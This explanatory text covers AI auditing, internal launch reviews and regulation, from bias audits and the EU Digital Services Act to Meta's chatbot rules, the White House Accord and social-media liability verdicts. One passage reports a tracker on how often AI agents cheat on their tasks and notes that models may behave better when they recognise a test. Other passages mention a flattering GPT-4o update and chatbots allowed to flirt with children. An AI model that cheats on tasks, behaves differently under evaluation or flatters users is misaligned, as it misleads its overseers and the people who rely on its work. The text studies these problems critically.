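Public tests can improve products even when testers have no power over the companies. *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of face-analysis software, is the classic example. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had systems sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female. The systems misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

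Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
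| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies had all improved, and two of them had nearly eliminated the gap. Public pressure is a plausible reason, but the named companies weren't chosen at random, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have done well by tuning its system to similar portraits, without improving as much on blurry security camera pictures.

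IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its own test on similar photographs, far below the 17.0% Raji and Buolamwini measured. The two tests were not identical, so the gap doesn't prove that IBM was dishonest, but customers who saw only the company's figure would have thought its system much more accurate.

*Gender Shades* measured how accurately software guessed people's sex from their faces, but did not examine whether anyone should use software for this. Microsoft later decided to withdraw its own feature for doing so.

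In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as talk, cheat on the work they are given. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

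A product company that switched from Google's Neon model to its Flash model would be choosing one that cheated nearly eight times as often in these tests. Buyers should therefore ask which model a product uses, not only which company made the model.

The smaller differences are harder to interpret. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would badly mislead a company whose product resembled that scenario. The ranking also covers only the scenarios Gray Swan chose, and developers can now train their models to do well on similar ones. Some models may behave better because they recognise a test. The tracker is therefore most useful for identifying large gaps between models and helping companies decide what to test in their own products. Companies still have to run those tests,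 such as checking what a toy bear will say to a four-year-old.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry it ranks, since AI companies have sponsored red-teaming contests on its platform. This is a good reason for another organisation to try to reproduce its figures, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was among the first laws to require audits of AI. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have the software independently audited for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the software.

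The audit rests on the selection rate, the share of a group that the software puts through to the next stage. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Auditors calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require calculations for age or disability. It also sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using software with a ratio of 0.75, even though a rule of thumb in federal guidelines treats anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

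A ratio of 0.75 is stronger evidence of unequal treatment when there are more applicants. With 100 women and 100 men, software that treated both groups equally would still produce a gap of ten percentage points or more by chance about one time in seven. With 1,000 of each, it almost never would. Unlike a test with matched CVs, the ratio doesn't compare applicants with the same qualifications. A ratio close to 1 also doesn't prove that the software picks good employees, because selecting people at random would give a similar ratio.

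The city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose one employer's software selects 200 of 400 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. A second employer's software selects 100 of 200 men and 400 of 800 women, a ratio of 1. Together they select 50% of men and 47.8% of women, a ratio of 0.96. The first employer could then publish the pooled ratio, even though it mostly reflects the second employer's data.

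These weaknesses matter less if hardly anyone publishes an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some use no such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the rules, which cover only software that carries more weight than any other criterion or can overrule human judgement. An outsider can't tell these cases from a violation, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

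An employer whose audit goes badly also has a reason not to publish the results, because a published ratio of 0.5 could help rejected applicants sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation, though each day of illegal use is a separate violation.

New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was never likely to work, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The city could begin by making every large employer state whether it uses such software, so that a missing audit from one that does would suggest non-compliance.

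### Annual audits in Europe and Illinois

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem. The European Commission publishes a list of the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. For every duty in the Act, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative. A platform that receives criticism has a month to report how it will respond. The first reports came out in late 2024.

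The Act covers matters much closer to public benefit than a selection rate, such as whether a platform has reduced serious risks to children or to people's mental well-being, but these are harder to audit. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but there is no agreed test for whether its measures against harm to teenagers are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. In the first round, auditors relied partly on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied. One negative conclusion also makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a late report can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores a danger to children.

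Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of the large companies that train the most advanced AI models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), calls the law the first in any state to require this. The law applies to a company like OpenAI but not to a toymaker that buys access to its models, so it doesn't require anyone to audit what a talking teddy bear tells children.

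A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. A large developer may release several models between audits, and OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was in full release for only a few days. The Illinois auditors' findings will stay useful longer if they examine how a developer makes decisions, such as whether it ran its promised tests before each release, than if they test only the current model. The regulator could require an extra audit after a serious incident.

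### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. The Digital Services Act still lets platforms choose their auditors, but it bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

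A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. The evidence for it is unusually good, though it comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Half the plants hired their own pollution auditors, as usual. The other half were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

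The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random rechecks still seem worth copying, because a regulator doesn't need to do many. If it repeats one audit in ten, an auditor who files ten false reports has a 65% chance of having at least one rechecked.

However, Gujarat's auditors had the advantage of an agreed method for measuring smoke. Two honest auditors of a chatbot may reach different verdicts because they have different ideas of what to check.

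### What the auditor checks

Kim and colleagues try to reduce that disagreement with a standard procedure. They distinguish an audit, which looks mainly at a finished system's results, from what they call assurance, which also examines how people built the system and continues throughout its life. Their assessors identify who is responsible for each stage, interview those people using prepared questions, and compare the process and its results with a written list of good practices. They then recommend improvements in a final report.

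The procedure's designers tried it on a tool that labels business documents in a large company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts about the procedure. The early results are encouraging, since the procedure could be used in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each. But the designers ran the trials themselves, and nobody has yet given the same system to two independent teams to see whether they reach the same verdict. That would be the most direct test of whether the criteria are clear enough.

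An auditor with clear criteria still needs access. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses and other people's private conversations, but a company that decides alone what to withhold can also hide whatever embarrasses it. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential passages from the public version of its audit report, but regulators get the full text and an explanation for each removal. This is a sensible compromise because someone without a financial interest can check whether the removed passages were really confidential.

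Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to use the same Act to request internal data from large platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Independent testers who have no right to request internal data depend on companies' promises of legal protection for people who report flaws.

Companies can use even a careful test as advertising. After PIRG's 2026 report, the toymaker Miko told Giella that PIRG had named its robot as having the most consistent safety guardrails. Miko didn't mention that PIRG advised families to avoid AI toys altogether. The robot was also one of three toys in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which rated the overall risk of AI toys as "Unacceptable". The two groups' findings are compatible, since a toy can be the best of seven and still be bad for a child.

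Miko added that it beats leading general-purpose models on its own child-safety tests. Those models are not made for children, so this is a low standard for a children's robot. A company that quotes an outside test should have to link to the full report and state which version of the product the testers used, when they tested it and what they concluded overall. Retailers could enforce this immediately, because they already control what sellers write in a listing.

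## Who inside the organisation can stop a release

Outsiders usually find a product's faults after people have bought it. Employees can find them earlier, but this helps only if someone who learns of a fault has both the power and a reason to delay the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers were uneasy about it.

Suppose a tester at a toy company finds in mid-November that a new talking bear explains how to light a match in about one long conversation in ten. She tells the product manager, whose job is to get the bear into shops before Christmas, and he adds the fault to a list of things to fix in January. Both have done what the company asked, but children will still get the faulty bear. The company's mistake was to let the product manager decide whether to hold the release, because he had the most to lose from a delay.

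### A launch review

A launch review is a formal process for deciding whether a product is ready for the public. It starts with an impact assessment, ideally while the product is still being designed. The company writes down who might gain or lose, how badly things could go wrong and how likely that is.

The evidence file contains all the test results, including failed tests, and the exact model, instructions and filters that the testers used. A named owner, who is one person and not a department, makes sure the file is complete, and answers for the bear's safety after launch.

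Reviewers then compare the file with release criteria that the company set before testing. One criterion might be that 300 long conversations about household dangers produce no instructions for lighting a fire. By the rule of three, passing would put the failure rate in such conversations below about 1%. The faulty bear would probably have failed within the first few dozen conversations.

Someone needs the right to block a launch, preferably a head of safety who doesn't report to the product manager. The product team needs a way to appeal, because reviewers can be wrong or too cautious. But if the chief executive can overrule the head of safety with a quick phone call, the head of safety can do little more than object. The company could require the chief executive to give written reasons for overruling a block and send them to the board. The chief executive could still release the product,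 but couldn't later claim not to have known about the safety concerns.

Finally, the company records who made the decision, on what evidence and over whose objections. If the bear causes harm, investigators can then tell whether the reviewers missed the fault, underestimated it, or reported it and were overruled. Better tests would help in the first case but not in the last.

A toymaker with a dozen employees may have nobody who is independent of the launch. It could give an outside consultant the right to block it, but a consultant who wants more work from the toymaker has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor the company pays.

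### Auditing a product from the inside

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early and detailed procedure for auditing an AI product inside a company before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The procedure borrows from older industries, such as medical devices, whose makers must keep a file documenting every stage of development. It has five stages, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

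1. In scoping, auditors ask what the product is for, whom it might affect and which of the company's principles apply. For the booth, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer.
2. In mapping, they record who is responsible for what, interview the engineers and list the ways the product could fail. They realise that the booth may exclude some autistic people, and people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual.
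3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents on the data and the model, and may make the product team write any that are missing. About 78% of the people in the booth's training photographs are 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test it on older customers.
4. In testing, they check the product for the failures that worry them most.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the product team on how to reduce the remaining risks.

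Raji and colleagues describe this work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think it has to be. However, the auditors have no power under the procedure beyond informing a decision to abandon a product, which managers make. The procedure also doesn't specify which products to audit, so a company could apply it perfectly to a photo booth and never to software that screens families for child abuse, the paper's other example.

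Internal review has since become more standardised. Companies can now follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and other researchers have designed an audit procedure for New York's hiring law. Kim and colleagues built on the 2020 procedure, but they say audits in general rarely make organisations accountable, partly because auditors focus on a model's results and learn too little about the organisation around it.

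### What model cards leave out

Some internal review documents become public. Several of the same researchers had proposed one such document, the model card, in 2019. It is a short summary of a model's intended uses, known limits and test results for different groups of people. The card for the photo booth's model would warn against treating a smile as proof that someone is happy. System cards, such as OpenAI's, are usually much longer and also cover the safety measures around the model and the developer's tests before release.

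A parent can learn very little about a talking bear from a model card, because the model's developer writes it before the toymaker has chosen the bear's instructions, filters or recommended age. The card may also describe a model the bear no longer uses. Even the card for a developer's own chatbot mostly contains test results, not the argument over whether they were good enough, so readers seldom learn whether anyone inside the company objected.

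Product companies could publish their own cards. The bear's card could be a single page listing the model, the date it last changed, the ages and conversation lengths the company tested, the number of failures, and the person responsible for safety. Most of this would already be in the evidence file.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta approved rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, even though it had a formal approval process. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that Reuters reported on in August 2025. Staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour was acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News carried the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

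Under these rules, a chatbot could hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and comment on the child's attractiveness, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease if it added that the claim was untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

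Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were mistakes that contradicted company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations with minors. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the revised document. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romantic content with teenagers.

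The approvers may have read the passages about children and accepted them. Or the lawyers may have looked for legal problems and the engineers for unclear instructions, each group assuming another had thought about children. A record of their reasons would show which happened. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of the rules and said he intended to find out who had approved them and how long they had applied. Another senator, Ed Markey, objected that Meta had changed the rules only after Reuters exposed them. Markey's criticism is more damaging because any company can make a mistake in 200 pages, but Meta's own checks apparently never corrected this one.

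Extra signatures can make an approval less reliable. Suppose each of three departments would catch half of all dangerous rules if it reviewed them alone. If all three work independently and just as carefully, they will miss one in eight (0.5³). If each is less careful because two others are checking, and catches only one in five, they will miss 51% (0.8³), slightly more than one careful department would miss alone. To avoid this, a company can give each signatory a separate question. For example, one person could sign specifically for what the chatbot may say to children.

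### Does review turn into paperwork?

Meta's rules support the common objection that, under formal review, staff learn what gets a form approved and the signatures end up protecting the company more than its users. Raji and colleagues saw this danger in checklists and recommended asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of letting them tick yes or no.

Research on the people who do this work partly supports the objection. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners still face limited training, uneven support from their organisations and a lack of methods that suit their daily work. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that about 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. These practices included taking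 training (42.6%) and asking about the limitations of their data or model (38.3%), neither of which has to delay a release.

The same study also describes a tool that one manager's company used for data requests, which recorded where the data came from and on what terms. Each approved request got a number that went into the product's record, so security or compliance staff could look it up later. People had a reason to enter these details because they needed the tool to get their data. The researchers concluded that small measures like this helped with gaps in accountability.

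Interviews and surveys can't show whether a review made a product safer, but a company can test its own reviewers. It can occasionally plant a serious fault in an evidence file and see whether they catch it. This is a better test than counting the launches they delayed or changed, since a low count may just mean that teams fix obvious faults before the review.

### When each company thinks the other has checked

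A review by the toymaker covers only part of the bear, because another company supplies the model. The contract between them divides the work, often through the developer's standard terms. The table shows where checks can be missed by both companies.

| Subject | What the developer may assume | What the toymaker may assume | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer follows the rules it accepted | The developer would have refused an unsuitable product | Who checks that a product for children is allowed |
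| Test results | The toymaker will test the finished bear | The developer's safety tests cover the bear | Which tests the developer ran, with which filters, and which ones the toymaker must run |
| Model changes | A better average score means a better model for everyone | The bear will behave as it did when tested | How much notice the toymaker gets, and how long the old version stays available |
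| Incidents | The toymaker will report problems | The developer monitors the traffic | Who tells whom, and how quickly |

Google's terms prohibit using Gemini in products for under-18s, but PIRG still found it in toys. A rule like this lets the developer blame the toymaker afterwards, but it protects children only if somebody checks that toymakers follow it. Test results can also mislead. If a developer tested its own chatbot with all its filters on, the results don't apply to a toy bear that uses the same model without them.

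A toymaker might want 30 days' notice of a model change so it can repeat its tests, but a developer that discovers a dangerous fault shouldn't wait 30 days to fix it. Their contract could allow urgent changes as long as the developer tells its customers the same day. A small toymaker probably can't negotiate such terms with OpenAI or Google. It could instead download a model and control the updates itself, but it would lose the developer's monitoring.

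Kim and colleagues' procedure includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. If the two companies filled one in together before the bear went on sale, an empty row would reveal a missing check.

### Reasons to launch anyway

Even when work is clearly divided, the people who decide on a launch may gain more from going ahead than from waiting. Suppose a delay would cost the toymaker $60,000 in Christmas sales, and launching the faulty bear carries a 2% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss from launching is $100,000, so the company should delay. But if the product manager gets a $10,000 bonus for launching on time and will probably have changed jobs before any lawsuit, he has a good reason to launch.

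The company could hold back part of the manager's bonus for six months and pay it only if the bear stays within its guardrails. That would give the manager a reason to care about what happens after launch, but also a reason to hide incidents, so someone else would have to count them. The company should also never pay the head of safety according to how many products launch. Growth targets create the same pressure without a bonus. In October 2025, for example, ChatGPT's staff received a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

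Competition makes delaying a release more expensive. If one toymaker holds back its bear, parents may buy a rival's, but no company falls behind if all of them wait. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blames such "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions by the leading AI developers (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

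Staff who object also need protection. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, both helped write the 2020 audit procedure. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google called it a resignation, and Gebru called it a firing. Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. Whatever the merits of each case, colleagues who saw them go could reasonably have concluded that objecting was risky.

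The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that led to the latest push for safety (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it was acting on concerns raised by its own researchers, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due at the White House, so it's hard to tell how much the researchers' objections would have achieved without public pressure.

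### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor to check them too, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

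The Accord originally set no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

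In early December it was too soon to judge whether the companies would comply with the Accord. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced way to enforce it, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline.

The Accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, for example if one hired a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound.

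The controls focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. A company could satisfy them and still release a chatbot that flatters its users or encourages them to depend on it. Toymakers haven't signed, so none of them has promised the White House an internal safety team for products such as talking bears.

Duball writes that the companies should give the staff who oversee the controls enough power to keep models from hacking, but neither Duball nor Mascellino mentions a right to stop a release. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by giving a few employees a new title and signing a contract with an auditor. The commitment would be easier to judge if each company published who leads the oversight team, whom that person reports to, and whether that person can delay a launch over the product team's objections.

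## Regulation and liability

The White House Accord is voluntary, but a company that breaks the law can lose the right to sell its product, pay a fine, or owe money to the people it hurt. The law can apply before a product goes on sale, while people are using it, or after it has harmed someone.

| Legal route | Who has to prove what | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The company shows that the product is safe and works | Software that reads X-rays | Products whose makers don't call them medical |
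| Continuing duties | The company shows that it monitors the product and follows set procedures | The EU AI Act, California's companion-chatbot law | A company can follow a procedure that doesn't work |
| Liability after harm | The injured person shows what the company did wrong and that it caused the harm | The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube | People who can't prove their case or can't afford to try |

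### Approving medical software

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays generally needs permission from the FDA. For the riskiest devices, it must supply scientific evidence that the product is safe and effective, often from trials with patients. Most AI devices go through an easier process called 510(k), where the company shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Software can therefore pass without evidence that patients do better with it than without it.

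Approval works best for products that stay the same, but developers keep retraining AI software. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which covers specified updates in advance. For example, a company whose software detects a disease on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Its plan would describe that change, set out the data, tests and pass marks for each new version, and assess the risks. Once the plan was authorised, the company could release any version that passed the tests, with no further review. It would need a new review to make the software detect a different disease.

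This is a sensible way to handle updates because the company commits to its pass marks before it sees the results. But if a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptably worse version, a company that tries ten such versions has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The plan should therefore require fresh test data or stronger evidence when the company tries again.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

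The FDA classifies software as a medical device based on its intended use, which the agency judges largely by what the company says about the product. An app sold as a way to diagnose rashes is a device. A general chatbot may answer the same question about a rash, but its maker can say it only provides information. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records and said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

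Chatbots have so many uses that the FDA could hardly review them all, which is a good reason not to treat every chatbot as a medical device. Yet people use chatbots to decide whether they need a doctor, regardless of the disclaimers, and Bean and colleagues found in an Oxford trial that this can go badly even when the model can produce the right answer. A reasonable boundary would depend on what a company builds as well as what it claims. A company that adds a feature for connecting medical records clearly expects medical questions, so regulators could require it to test that feature with members of the public.

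### The EU AI Act after the delay

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest continuing duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, document how it works and check that it meets the Act's requirements. In most cases the provider does this check itself. After the sale, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, and correct the system if it no longer complies.

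Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including exploiting people's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
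| 2 August 2026 | A duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices |

A system already on sale when the rules for it take effect generally doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to sell early and then avoid improvements that would require them to comply.

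A talking toy bear can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act only if EU toy law requires an independent body to check it. That check is usually unnecessary when the maker follows official standards. A new EU toy law covers risks to children's mental health, but it doesn't apply until August 2030.

Once the duties apply, the provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes how hard it can be to tell when such a modification has occurred. In one scenario, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more older patients, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds rules to treat age groups more fairly. The hospital's engineers also make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy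 stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

The Act partly answers this, because changes that a provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA takes a similar approach. The hospital engineers' changes are harder to classify because the provider had not planned them.

In the same scenario, the provider has sold the system to twelve healthcare institutions. If each one adjusts its copy, a safety test at one hospital may not apply to the others. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion an auditor could use to decide whether two such copies are the same system, and recommends more precise, testable descriptions of what each system is for. The proposal is conceptual and untested as a compliance procedure, but it would help with toys too. "A friendly companion for children" is almost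 impossible to test, but an inspector could check a toy described as one that "answers questions from children aged four to six for up to an hour, and never explains how to light a fire".

### California's companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A talking toy bear that remembers its owner might qualify. The operator must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have and publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to crisis services.

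An operator that knows a chatbot user is a minor must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to do something sexually explicit. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

These duties are easy to check, but they provide little evidence of whether users benefit. A rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting it. OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so a typical teenager would never see the three-hour reminder. It could still help the few who talk to a chatbot all evening.

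The enforcement rule may matter more than the duties, because it makes some small claims worth bringing. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

### A toy in Britain and the same chatbot online

British product-safety law was written for physical goods. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new safety rules, but it defines a product as a tangible item. The rules can cover software inside the item, so officials can treat the plush bunny that gave testers sexual answers as an unsafe toy and order its seller to withdraw it.

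If the seller put the same chatbot on a website, these powers probably wouldn't apply, even though a child could get the same answers. British law on compensation has a similar limit. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but the Act covers only "goods or electricity", and it is doubtful whether software alone counts as goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing those rules. Other laws cover parts of the gap, including the Online Safety Act for some web services, but a parent would reasonably expect the protection to depend on what the chatbot does to the child, not on whether it is inside a toy.

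### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and said compulsive use worsened her depression and made her hate her appearance. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) calls that week's verdicts in California and New Mexico the first in which juries held technology companies at least partly liable for such harm to young users.

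The lawyers had to get around Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. They argued that the harm came from the apps' design features, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. AEI's *High stakes as country's first social media addiction trial nears* explains that Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case go to trial on theories of negligence, or failing to take reasonable care, and negligent failure to warn users of the risks.

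Internal documents helped Kaley's lawyers show what Meta knew and wanted. One said that to do well with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience, though compulsive use is one reason they might.

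The documents could not show what Instagram had done to Kaley in particular. Meta and Google pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury found that the apps were a "substantial factor" in the harm. It didn't have to find that they were the only cause, or even the main one.

Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) splits the award into $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Meta had to pay 70%, or $4.2 million. It took in that much every 11 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was $201 billion. But about 2,000 other lawsuits were tied to this test case, and the same award in each would total $12 billion.

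### What happened next

Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, ABC News, 2026). The main legal question is whether a complaint about autoplay or a recommended feed is really a complaint about other people's posts, in which case Section 230 might block it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Daily Journal that no early verdict means much until the appeal courts have dealt with this question and with the companies' free-speech defence (*Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*, 2026).

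The next plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his case against Meta in July without being paid. According to Meta, he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram. Those facts would have made it very hard to prove that Instagram's design had injured him.

Meta settled with another plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled soon after (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026). In the separate federal litigation, a Kentucky school district settled before its June trial. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*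 reports that the next trial, in a case brought by schools in Tucson, is set for January 2027. Confidential settlements may compensate the people who sue, but they keep evidence from the public and leave other companies unsure what the law requires.

The states got more when Meta agreed to settle with nearly all of them in August, days into a federal trial. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the terms, which needed a court's approval. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and be blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either restriction. Meta would also hide like counts from them, mute their notifications during school hours, and pay for an independent auditor who could take concerns to the states.

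MLex (2026) puts the minimum payment at $12.1 billion over ten years, with $5 billion more if rivals adopt similar features. Even the full $17 billion would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, add that YouTube and TikTok would together have to pay a matching sum before the states received the extra money. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour. These conditions are a clever response to the fear that a company that protects teenagers will lose them to a competitor, but they also let Meta keep billions if its competitors refuse.

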